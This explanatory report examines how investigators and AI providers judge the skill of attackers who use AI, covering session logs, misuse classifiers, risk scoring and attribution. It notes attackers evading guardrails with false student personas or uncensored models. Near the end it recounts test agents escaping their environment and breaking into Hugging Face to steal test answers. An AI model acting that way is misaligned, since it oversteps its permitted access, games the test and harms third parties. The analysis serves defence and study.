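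Legitimate professionals have similar gaps. Kramer used Codex to build a set of tools for three operating systems in under four weeks, and acknowledged having little experience developing for some of those systems. Kramer's session logs would presumably show a lot of delegation, and a stranger who read only the parts about a system Kramer had little experience with might think Kramer was a beginner.

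Investigators who call an operator a novice should therefore say which skill the operator lacks. The bulk-email operator chose targets competently and knew email providers well, which an investigator might not expect of someone described only as a novice.

### Short prompts and borrowed words

Short, badly spelled prompts are weak evidence that an operator knows little, because an experienced criminal in a hurry may write the same way. The wording may also not reflect how the operator types. The French-speaking operator dictated to the agent in French, according to their instruction file, and speech recognition can both add mistakes and tidy up clumsy phrasing. An investigator can rely more on the content of a request than on its spelling. For example, someone who asks an agent why messages are failing their signature check has at least located the problem.

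Long, expert prompts can make an operator seem to understand more than they do. The security company CloudSEK recovered prompts from an operation that had collected more than 12,000 records of secret administrator accounts on WordPress websites. The prompts included a reusable Chinese template that falsely presented the work as an authorised test. An operator can paste such a template without understanding all of it, just as earlier attackers ran programs that others had written. A prompt that refers to an error the agent has just made is harder to copy from someone else, because nobody could have written it in advance.

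### How session logs reach investigators

Nearly all the logs described here became available because an operator was careless or lost control of a machine. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that his team studied files that attackers had accidentally exposed online. The OALABS attacker lost his logs when a server's owner noticed him. Operators who protect their machines are therefore largely missing from this evidence. They may well be more skilled on average, although the Bissa server shows that capable operators also expose their records.

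Talos calls its material "a significant corpus" but gives no total and does not explain how it chose the cases it described. The study can show that a certain kind of operator exists and how one operator's abilities differed from task to task, but not what share of AI-using attackers are novices or how often novices ask basic questions compared with other operators. A basic question seems to be strong evidence that the operator is a novice, but nobody can calculate its likelihood ratio without those figures.

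The same gap affects Talos's broader conclusion that novices achieved limited results with AI while advanced users achieved far more. Its cases fit that pattern, but Talos chose them to illustrate a range of abilities. The OALABS attacker got into at least 14 companies with prompts like "recon this", so limited understanding did not always prevent access. He apparently earned nothing, though, which fits Talos's conclusion better.

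flyingpenguin argues that an attacker who runs a model on private hardware leaves nothing to audit. The provider would indeed have no record. But the agent is a separate program from the model, and it can save a session log wherever the model runs. In one of Talos's cases a Spanish-speaking operator abandoned a model that refused to help and switched to an uncensored one, and Talos still recovered the conversations that followed. Such a log would remain on the operator's machine.

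Even a complete log may not be accurate. *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post on Claude Code's logs as forensic evidence, points out that the logs have no protection against tampering, so anyone who controls the machine can change or delete them. An attacker could in principle plant a false conversation, but it would be much harder to invent a thousand sessions that agree with one another, with the dates on the files and with the victims' records.

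Investigators also need to check the agent's claims of success against those records. In the ARTEX campaign that Check Point examined, agents reported cryptocurrency thefts that never happened. A "PENTEST-REPORT" from the OALABS server is good evidence of what Claude told the attacker, but to confirm that a company lost data, an investigator would want the stolen files or the company's logs.

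## Can the AI provider recognise a novice operator?

An AI provider can often tell that a user does not understand the code its model is writing, because it has both the user's questions and the model's answers. It may also be able to link several accounts to one person and follow their work for months. An attacker who wipes a computer destroys the session logs on it but not the provider's records. If the attacker uses a coding agent, the provider also receives the results of the commands, because the model uses them to choose the next step.

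The provider cannot follow the code once the attacker takes it off the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to work on password-stealing malware. OpenAI could see the developer return to the same code across conversations, but it could not verify what happened elsewhere.

### How a provider finds a malicious account

The provider can begin monitoring before a user types anything, by comparing details of a new account, such as its internet address, with details that investigators have already linked to attackers. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. A ban this early may prevent harm, but the provider learns nothing about the operator's skill.

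Once an account is in use, automated classifiers check the user's exchanges with the model. According to Guru and colleagues, the classifiers on Anthropic's most capable models can immediately block some requests, such as those for ransomware or bulk data theft. Many other requests are ambiguous. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of ordinary tasks, such as translating text or changing code, that an attacker can misuse. It therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour over time rather than judging each exchange alone.

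Investigators then review suspicious accounts, look for others held by the same people and search outside sources for signs of real attacks. They find some cases in other ways. Anthropic's analysts ran their own search and found a Chinese group that was attacking Vietnamese infrastructure. Published research and private tips helped them find many accounts belonging to North Korean workers.

If the investigators confirm the misuse, the provider bans the accounts and may share indicators, such as internet addresses and email accounts, with other companies and the authorities. It also uses the case to improve its classifiers. After banning a criminal who had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of attack.

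A provider can do all this without deciding whether the operator is a novice. The operator's skill matters when the provider tries to estimate how much difference the AI made, which the companies call uplift.

### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller in the United Kingdom who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. The ransomware cost $400 alone, or $800 with a control panel and tools for managing infected computers. A crypter, which disguises a program so that antivirus products don't recognise it, cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were only for education and research.

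Anthropic concluded that the seller did not seem able to write or fix the malware's most difficult parts without Claude. These included the encryption, the defences against analysts and the code that manipulated the inner workings of Windows. The malware developed in stages as the seller kept directing Claude, from basic encryption to more advanced ways of delivering and controlling it.

A provider is well placed to collect such evidence because it can follow a program from the first request to the latest repair. But Anthropic illustrated the case with the seller's advertisements rather than the conversations, so outsiders have to take its judgement largely on trust. Anthropic was right to write that the seller "appears" unable to do the work, because a provider can't tell from people's requests what they could do alone. A good programmer who gave Claude every task would never be seen writing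 encryption either.

A malware analyst might have taken the seller for a competent criminal, although Anthropic saw that the seller depended on its model. Anthropic judged the malware capable, and it came with a separate decryption tool. If that tool worked, the seller had avoided the mistake that ruined Sicarii's ransomware. The seller also did business through an anonymous website and an encrypted email service, which suggests reasonable operational security.

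An operator who depends on AI does not necessarily lack understanding. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude to write code but knew a lot about how Windows works. The North Korean workers, who had obtained remote programming jobs under false identities, knew much less. Anthropic illustrated their questions with simulated prompts, such as how to check whether a programming language was installed and what a line containing a database address meant. Yet about 80 percent of their Claude use was consistent with holding a job, and their work apparently satisfied their employers.

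Knowing that an operator depends on AI helps a provider predict what a ban will achieve. The ransomware seller would have had trouble repairing or updating the product without a model, while the Russian-speaking developer could probably have continued, but more slowly. Either could have switched to another provider.

### Skill and risk in 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts to test whether an operator's skill indicates the risk they pose. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics (the broad aims that techniques serve). They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, which was the sum of three parts.

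| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent to do harm, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm requested, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences |

Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. To explain why they add the parts instead, Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. If this user scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 45. The provider would want to know about the exploit even though the user means no harm.

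Claude graded each operator's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, based on how much expertise the work required, how skilled the operator seemed, whether the tools were custom-made and how advanced they were. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which chooses many commands itself, so some of the skill Claude found may have been the agent's rather than the operator's. Guru and colleagues do not compare Claude's grades with those of human analysts.

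The researchers removed skill from the total score before calculating the correlation, so that they weren't comparing skill with itself. The correlation was 0.28, so more skilled operators tended to be somewhat riskier, but differences in skill accounted for only about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

Errors in Claude's grades could have hidden a stronger relationship. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the grades' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences:

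corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability

If the reliability were 0.5 (an invented figure), the corrected correlation would be about 0.40, and skill would still account for only 16 percent of the variation.

The choice of accounts may also have weakened the relationship between skill and risk. Anthropic was less likely to ban unskilled users who achieved nothing, or to have enough detail about them to include them in the study. The unskilled operators in the study were therefore probably riskier than unskilled operators in general.

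The number of techniques an operator used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, the least skilled operators used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An investigator could not reliably tell the two groups apart by counting techniques.

The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement from one machine to another. The 54 accounts that used AI for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Asking for help with lateral movement suggests that an operator is already inside somebody's network, while a person who asks for malware may never use it. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because such requests are also likely to score higher for impact.

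Even this marker misses most of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher. At least a third of the 832 accounts, or more than 270, had such a score, so fewer than one in five of them could have been among the 54 with the marker.

The study therefore suggests that a provider can see that an operator lacks understanding, but can infer little from this about how dangerous the operator is. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. These operators often did not directly understand the networks they had entered and left the details to AI. They still reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and one operator took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company.

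Unskilled operators may also be attempting riskier work. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of Guru and colleagues' study to 56.1 percent in the second, and more people with low or moderate skill used AI in live networks. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### How other providers judge skill and uplift

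OpenAI's investigators also judge skill from what operators know and the mistakes they make. In October 2025 they described a group of Chinese-speaking operators as "technically competent but unsophisticated". The group discussed fine points of using AES, a standard encryption method, to protect messages between its malware and the control server. But it used a single fixed key, so anyone who extracted the key from the malware could have read messages encrypted with it.

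The conversations showed that these operators knew a good deal about encryption and still chose a fixed key, which is weak, although they may have wanted a simple version for testing. An analyst with only the malware file might have concluded that they knew little about encryption. The operators also left implausible contact details in the signatures of their phishing emails, which looks more like carelessness than ignorance.

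Other OpenAI cases involved people with more obvious expertise. The Russian-speaking developer of password-stealing malware made many requests that required deep knowledge of Windows, along with routine ones such as generating passwords in bulk. In OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), another Russian-speaking malware developer knew the inner workings of Windows and took some steps to stay hidden. An investigator who saw only routine requests could have underestimated either developer.

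OpenAI found no evidence in its October 2025 cases that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's account of the ransomware seller because the two companies asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether the operators could have found the same help in public sources, while Anthropic asked what the seller could have done without Claude. A model's help can make a large difference to someone who could not have followed public instructions alone, even if it adds nothing to those instructions.

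OpenAI's finding is also more than a year old. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of attackers who, it believed, had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. The exploit let someone who already had a password bypass the second login check in a widely used administration tool.

Google's reports focus more on what attackers did with AI and which countries they were linked to than on how well individual operators understood their work. Google says that models lower the barrier to complex operations, and that attackers, like ordinary users, most often use them for research and troubleshooting. A troubleshooting request could come from a novice or from an expert saving time.

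Similarly, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) says that people still choose the targets and decide when to use malware, while AI lets them update it without deep expertise in every stage of development. This fits Cisco Talos's finding that operators often have uneven skills. A provider that sees only the stage where an operator needs help may therefore underestimate the operator's overall skill.

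### Why beginners' questions do not reveal attackers

Many students of computer security are beginners, and they ask how passwords get stolen and how exploits work. A provider that treated a lack of understanding as suspicious would flag a large number of honest people. Suppose a million people ask a model about computer security and 1,000 of them are attackers. The provider would risk flagging every beginner among the other 999,000.

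| | Asks beginners' questions | Asks the model to search a company's network for passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Honest users | 499,500 of 999,000 | 999 of 999,000 |
| Chance that the user is an attacker | about 0.1% | about 23% |

Attackers ask beginners' questions slightly more often than honest users do, so these questions barely change the probability that a user is an attacker. A request to search a network raises that probability far more, because few honest users make one. Even so, about three in four people who make this request are honest, such as security testers whose clients have given permission.

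A provider can't identify a novice from the user's own explanation alone. Microsoft has seen attackers pose as security students or analysts to get past a model's guardrails, and Google has seen them use invented expert roles. A user who claims to be a student may therefore be a real student, a novice criminal or an experienced spy.

An attacker who claims to be a student may be telling the truth, so confirming the claim would not show that the user is harmless. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations, and identified two of its operators as computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another.

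Providers can better distinguish students from attackers by looking at what a user does over time. A student may ask how an attack works and try it on a practice machine, while an attacker has to choose real victims and do something with their data. The difference is clearest late in an attack, so a provider that waits until then will harm fewer honest users but may act too late to protect the victim.

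### When the account belongs to someone else

A provider can misjudge an operator who is using another person's account. Attackers often steal API keys, which are codes that give a customer's software access to an AI service and bill the customer for its use. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a thief can resell the keys or use the AI at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

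A French-speaking political activist ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys, which mixed its requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. A ShinyHunters affiliate spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with one victim's key.

These practices make skill hard to judge because one account can contain the work of both a competent owner and an unskilled thief, as with the stolen Claude installation in the OALABS case. A thief can also spread their work over several accounts, so that the same basic question doesn't recur month after month in any one of them.

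A provider may still notice a stolen account if its use suddenly changes. If a shop has only used its key to answer customers' questions, and the key is then used to probe hospitals' servers, the provider has good reason to suspect theft. But the provider can't assume the shop sent the new requests, so it can't judge the shop's skill from them. Blocking the key also interrupts the shop's service, so the provider needs to contact the shop quickly.

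Resellers also make novices harder to recognise. Google describes services that give attackers anonymous access to AI models, and automated systems that open new accounts to exploit free trials. Unless the provider can link an operator's accounts, it can't tell what the same operator asked earlier.

Some buyers don't know which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. A novice criminal's questions to this service would not have reached Anthropic, but another criminal might later have used the novice's own Claude account.

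### When the provider sees only part of the work

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and operators who run one on their own computers avoid a provider's monitoring completely. A company that rents out access to such a model could still monitor its customers.

Operators also divide their work between providers, so no single provider has the whole conversation. The Chinese-speaking operators in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

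A provider that sees only part of an operator's AI use can overestimate or underestimate their skill. The FortiGate attacker planned with one AI service and turned to another when stuck, so the first provider might have seen a well-planned campaign and the second an operator who did not know what to do next.

Work can also appear scattered across accounts at a single provider. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts, most of which were used for a single task, such as setting up a private network or adapting a browser extension. Many were active during the same narrow periods, which suggested coordination. Viewed separately, the accounts could have belonged to several specialists or to one person who needed help with everything.

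Providers can recover some of the missing information by sharing what they find. Anthropic published enough detail about an influence operation for OpenAI to link it to people OpenAI had banned the year before. This helped show who was using several services. To compare what operators understood, the companies would need to share much more of the conversations, or at least detailed summaries of them.

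Google had no such records in the case of the previously unknown vulnerability. It did not think the attackers had used its own model, Gemini, and inferred AI use from the code, which contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. This was good evidence that AI had helped, but Google could not tell from it what the attackers had asked or whether they understood the exploit.

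### The cost to privacy

A provider can judge users' understanding only by examining what they write, and most of the people it monitors have done nothing wrong. Their conversations may contain medical questions, business plans or unfinished code. Privacy is particularly important to beginners, who may be reluctant to ask basic questions if a company is recording how little they know.

Some tools reduce how much people have to read. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, an automated tool that looks for patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. But a person or program had to examine that developer's own work to decide that the developer understood Windows and depended on Claude for the programming. A provider can protect privacy more easily when it studies users in general than when it judges one of them.

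Claude graded the skill of the operators in Guru and colleagues' study, and the researchers anonymised the data before publication. Grading every customer this way would still create a record of each one's apparent ability. Skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, so a provider would gain little safety from such records. It has a stronger case for examining an account after other evidence points to an attack.

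People who never agreed to the provider's terms may also lose privacy. An attacker's conversation can contain passwords, medical records or private messages stolen from victims. If the attacker has hijacked an account, investigators may have to read the owner's conversations to separate them from the attacker's. If companies shared full conversations with each other, they would expose this material again, which is a good reason to share technical indicators first.

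### Identity checks for security professionals

Security testers need help with many of the same tasks as attackers, and a model cannot tell from the request alone whether a tester has permission. Anthropic addresses this with its Cyber Verification Program. Guru and colleagues explain that the company sends riskier requests that could serve either purpose through it, so that people who defend computer systems can keep using its models for their work.

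Such a check gives the provider evidence from outside the conversation. In the invented example, about three in four of the people who asked the model to search a company's network were honest. If most of those professionals had verified accounts, the provider could apply stricter rules to everyone else without blocking so much legitimate work. A novice criminal would find it harder to pass as a professional just by telling a convincing story.

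Verification is less useful for identifying novices, because a verified professional may be a beginner in some areas and an expert who works alone may be unverified. Students and hobbyists may have no employer to vouch for them, so strict rules could keep honest learners from the tools they want to study.

Genuine credentials do not guarantee honest conduct either. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. A provider that accepted such rewards as proof of good character would have admitted this affiliate.

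Verified accounts also become more attractive to thieves. Anthropic reports that attackers have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programs for trusted users. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it. The criminal had ways of defeating identity checks at other online services, including fake verification pages that captured a victim's session after the victim completed a real check.

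A provider has to keep monitoring verified accounts for signs that someone else has taken over or that the owner is working without permission. Before the riskiest tasks, it could ask for more specific evidence, such as confirmation from the organisation whose network the user wants to test. This would be direct evidence of permission, which neither the user's skill nor their job title can establish.

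## Can the traces show who carried out an attack?

An AI provider can sometimes match an account to a name. Other investigators usually start from a victim's computers and have to work out which person, group or government was responsible, a task security specialists call attribution.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the attacker got in and what the malware did. On the operational level, they combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have run it. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because the answers depend less on files and logs and more on judgement. A finding that the operator was a novice belongs on the operational level,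 since it describes the attacker without naming anyone.

### From shared code to a name

Investigators often begin by linking one attack to another. Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, shared important modules with a later spying program called Duqu. The code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both programs. If hundreds of criminals had been using the code, the overlap would not have supported that conclusion. Attackers also reuse servers and domain names to save money and effort, which can help investigators link attacks that use different code.

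Working hours can suggest where attackers are. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the group's control servers were active during Shanghai's business hours and off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Language can help too. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in an espionage program called Careto that it thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can fake both kinds of clue fairly easily.

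Much of the most convincing evidence of identity comes from mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used to ask for technical help in a post containing an email address with his real name. The CV in the OALABS attacker's session logs gave investigators similar help. A reused username is far more likely to lead investigators to an attacker than a flaw in the attacker's code, though the flaw may reveal how little the attacker knows.

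Linking a person to an organisation takes more steps. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was tracking an attacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. An online photo album had a folder called "office", and details in the pictures led Hartley to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing because the evidence came from several sources.

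Governments can draw on sources that companies don't have, such as intercepted calls. After a series of computer break-ins at American agencies came to light in 1998, investigators checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

Rid and Buchanan doubt that any formula could replace this work, and they warn that mathematical models can make a judgement look more precise than it is. A likelihood ratio is still useful for checking how much a single clue adds, as long as the investigator says which figures are guesses. Rid and Buchanan also argue that "attribution is what states make of it", because governments decide how much effort to spend on a case and when the answer is good enough to act on.

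### How AI blurs the older clues

A model writes code with the same habits of layout, naming and structure for every customer, and Arctic Wolf believes this convergence "obscures traditional attribution signals". If two unrelated criminals ask the same model for the same kind of program, the results may look like the work of one author. Code written mostly by a model also contains less of the programmer's own style, which some classifiers use to identify who wrote it.

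A clue to who wrote malware can lose much of its value if an AI model writes the same code for many people. Suppose an investigator finds an unusual routine in new malware and recognizes it from a known group, which uses it in half of its programs. Before this discovery, the group was one of 100 equally likely authors. If only one in 1,000 programs by the other groups contains the routine, the likelihood ratio is 500, and the probability that the known group wrote the malware rises from 1 percent to about 83 percent. If a popular model makes the routine common enough to appear in one in 20 of those programs, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability reaches only about 9 percent.

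Robert McArdle, a research director at the security company Trend Micro, told Assured (2025) that less mature companies often assume that two files come from the same attacker because they look alike. With AI-written code, he said, "that connection no longer holds".

Fluent text removes another clue. Investigators used to look in phishing emails for language mistakes that might show how an attacker's native language differed from the victim's. The Chinese-speaking group that used a fixed encryption key had ChatGPT write phishing messages in English, Japanese, and both simplified and traditional Chinese, according to OpenAI. A recipient of one of the Japanese messages could have learned little about the sender from its grammar.

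AI also weakens attempts to identify attackers by the resources an attack required. Stuxnet's complexity helped narrow the list of suspects to a few governments, but Amazon's FortiGate case showed that complex code alone is no longer such a good sign of a large team. Other required resources can still help identify an attacker. Even with a coding agent to help with the programming, Stuxnet's makers would have needed hard-to-get details of one nuclear plant and probably a set of centrifuges of the same type for testing.

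### Trend Micro's imitation of an espionage group

Security companies publish detailed reports on attackers' methods so that others can defend themselves, but attackers read them too. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues at Trend Micro tested whether AI could turn such a report back into malware. They used the company's own analysis of Earth Alux, an espionage group.

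The researchers used the AI tools to generate code that imitated several parts of the group's toolkit, including the first stage of its backdoor and its methods of staying on a computer. They did this first in Python and then in C. The code resembled the original as far as the published report had described it, but someone with technical knowledge would still have had to turn it into working malware.

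How much knowledge this takes is less clear. In ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, McArdle said the code needed "a little bit of tweaking", but what is a little for a malware researcher could be far too much for a novice. The FortiGate attacker could not adapt a published exploit. But the test used Claude Opus 4, which is now well behind the best models, so a novice today would probably have less to fix.

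Flores and colleagues tested whether AI could produce a partial copy, but did not test whether the copy would fool an analyst who knew the original well. A copy made from a report can reproduce only what the report describes. If the company that wrote the report withheld some details, it can check whether a suspected imitation contains them, much as police withhold details of a crime to test confessions.

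McArdle recommends leaving out some of the lowest-level code for a different reason: publishing it makes the malware easier to rebuild. Rid and Buchanan, however, argue that publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets other researchers improve on it and helps potential victims protect themselves. Flores and colleagues also think the benefits of publishing clearly outweigh the risks.

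They recommend attributing attacks with the Diamond Model rather than by matching techniques alone. In this model, analysts consider the adversary, its infrastructure, its victims and its capabilities together. An imitator can copy a capability from a report, but would also have to choose victims and use the stolen data in ways that fit the group being imitated. That makes the deception harder, though attackers have sometimes also used servers linked to other groups.

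### Planted mistakes

A false flag is a clue that an attacker plants to make investigators blame someone else. Flores and colleagues cite North Korean groups that added Russian-language material to their programs. Attackers could use the same trick to hide their skill.

An attacker can plant some signs of incomprehension with very little effort, because a comment that explains the obvious or a spare script that could never run does not affect the attack. In the earlier invented example, impossible imports appeared in 5 percent of novices' attacks and 0.1 percent of other operators' attacks, a likelihood ratio of 50. If the other operators planted one as a decoy in another 2 percent of their attacks, the ratio would fall to about 2.4.

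A capable group might have a reason to disguise its work as an amateur's. Rid and Buchanan note that there are more incidents than investigators can handle, so the damage often determines how thoroughly anyone investigates. An espionage group that had caused no obvious damage might hope that a victim who saw amateurish code would close the case early. The disguise has a drawback, because analysts such as Arctic Wolf's search for the marks of AI-written code and would be more likely to find the file.

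Investigators can give more weight to signs that would take a lot of time or effort to fake. Few attackers would spend weeks failing to break into networks they wanted to enter, or ask an agent the same basic questions for months, just to mislead someone who might later recover the records. But nobody knows how often experts pose as novices, because those who succeed would appear in the published cases as novices.

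### The operator's own language

AI can hide an attacker's native language in a finished email, but many people give a model instructions in the language they know best. Some of that text ends up in the malware as comments or planning notes. Arctic Wolf used such traces, along with variable names and other text, to sort AI-assisted malware into six language clusters.

| Language | Capability of the malware | Examples of what Arctic Wolf found | Confidence |
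|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | High | Ransomware and control panels, with comments in the language of the prompts | High |
| English | Low to high | Working password stealers and programs that could never run | Medium |
| Portuguese, including Brazilian | Low to medium | Emoji in comments, and deceptive messages that mixed languages | High |
| Turkish | Medium | Tools for testing antivirus evasion, written one module at a time | High |
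| Indonesian | Low to medium | Kits for attacking websites | High |
| Chinese | Medium to high | Planning notes in simplified characters and DeepSeek citation markers | Medium |

Arctic Wolf does not explain how it set the confidence levels or report how many files were in each cluster. The lower rating for English makes sense, because people all over the world write code in English and models often do so by default. The company inferred the Chinese cluster from its YARA rules, which may explain that cluster's medium rating.

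These clusters are compatible with Arctic Wolf's warning about convergence, because a model can make programs by a Turkish and a Brazilian criminal similar in structure while each program keeps notes in its author's own language. The notes point to a large community of speakers, not to one group. They don't establish a country either, since many Russian speakers, for example, live outside Russia.

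Language is also a poor guide to skill. The Russian samples were the most mature, but a novice can write in Russian, and the English cluster ranged from working malware to nonsense.

AI has probably made language clues easier to fake. Attackers who wanted Turkish comments in their code used to need some Turkish, but now they can ask a model to write them. Prompts in a long session log are much better evidence, because an operator typically writes them to get work done and doesn't expect an investigator to read them. An investigator still has to check that the operator wrote them, since attackers share templates and steal other people's installations.

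Evidence from outside the code is also useful. OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts whose technical indicators overlapped with those in a report by Trellix, a security company, on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. A shared server or account is stronger evidence than a shared method, which anyone could have copied from the report.

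### What an unattributed file shows

Arctic Wolf tied 1.4 percent of the files, roughly 310, to attackers or targeted attacks it already knew about. It described the rest as the work of "unknown or lower-skill actors", a phrase that combines a limit on what investigators could find out with a claim about the attackers' ability.

The 1.4 percent figure depends on how many files came from known groups and how many of those files the analysts could recognise. The groups produced 1.4 percent of the collection if the analysts recognised all of their files, but 14 percent if they recognised only one in ten. AI-written code probably makes recognition harder because it replaces some of the features that analysts would have matched.

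An investigator can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a known group, such as FunkSec, must be skilled. Calling the author of an unattributed file a novice therefore requires evidence from the file or the attacker's conduct, not just a missing name.

### An intrusion without a malicious operator

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The agents escaped the test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

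Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows what the victim could work out alone. The company had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the order of the attack, and identified the passwords and keys involved and which activity was a decoy. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model had powered the agents or who was behind them.

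Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log. It first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself.

Investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's models through conventional evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches connected the two investigations without anyone having to recognise the model from its style. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

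*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. The company recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took in less than five days, or about 160 an hour. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to this test or a similar one. From this and other evidence, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had been trying to cheat.

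Some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity would have been little help. The agents worked through the weekend, and their hours didn't indicate a time zone. Agents in separate test runs repeated one another's methods against the same target. Rid and Buchanan suggest that such repetition may come from a large organisation with confused lines of command. That would have been partly right, since OpenAI is large, but nobody there had ordered the break-in.

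Investigators could explain in great detail how the attack happened and name the company whose agents carried it out, but no person directed the attack, so it makes no sense to ask whether the operator was a novice. An analyst who saw only the victim's logs might still have tried to answer that question, and would probably have described a skilled and persistent intruder.

Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. He says that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis. This fits Rid and Buchanan's view that attribution is partly a political decision. A prosecutor would also have to deal with intent, because one offence under the Act applies only to someone who knowingly sends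 a program or command and intentionally causes damage. A log of what agents did does not show what the people who ran the test intended.

### AI chat records in court

American prosecutors charged Muneeb Akhter with that offence. He and his twin brother had worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company fired both brothers on 18 February 2025 but failed to cut off Muneeb's access, and over the next hour he deleted about 96 databases of government information.

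The indictment lists two questions to an AI tool among the acts that furthered the brothers' conspiracy. At about 4:58 p.m. Muneeb deleted a Department of Homeland Security database. A minute later he asked the tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases, and at 5:44 p.m. he asked how to clear the logs of a particular version of Windows. Prosecutors wrote that the brothers turned to AI when they "did not know the database commands" they needed.

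The first question suggests that Muneeb did not know how to clear the logs, but also that he knew what he had just done and wanted to hide it. A lack of technical understanding is therefore not evidence of innocence, and a request for help can itself reveal intent. Honest administrators also ask how to clear logs, but Muneeb asked a minute after destroying a government database, which makes the timing important evidence of his intent.

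Like many of the operators whose sessions Cisco Talos examined, he seems to have been capable at some tasks and ignorant of others. His questions suggest gaps in his knowledge, but the indictment also accuses him of creating programs to test stolen passwords on a hotel chain's website, and he was convicted in 2015 of breaking into a computer.

A chat record also can't show by itself who was typing. In this case, prosecutors had the brothers' spoken words as well. The indictment quotes Sohaib predicting that the authorities would "probably raid this place" and Muneeb replying that he would clean up. Tech.az, citing Ars Technica, reports that the brothers had forgotten to end a Microsoft Teams call, and that transcripts of the recording were key evidence at a trial in May 2026. The US Department of Justice announced that a jury had convicted Sohaib. Muneeb had asked the AI tool the questions,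 so those questions could be only indirect evidence against Sohaib.

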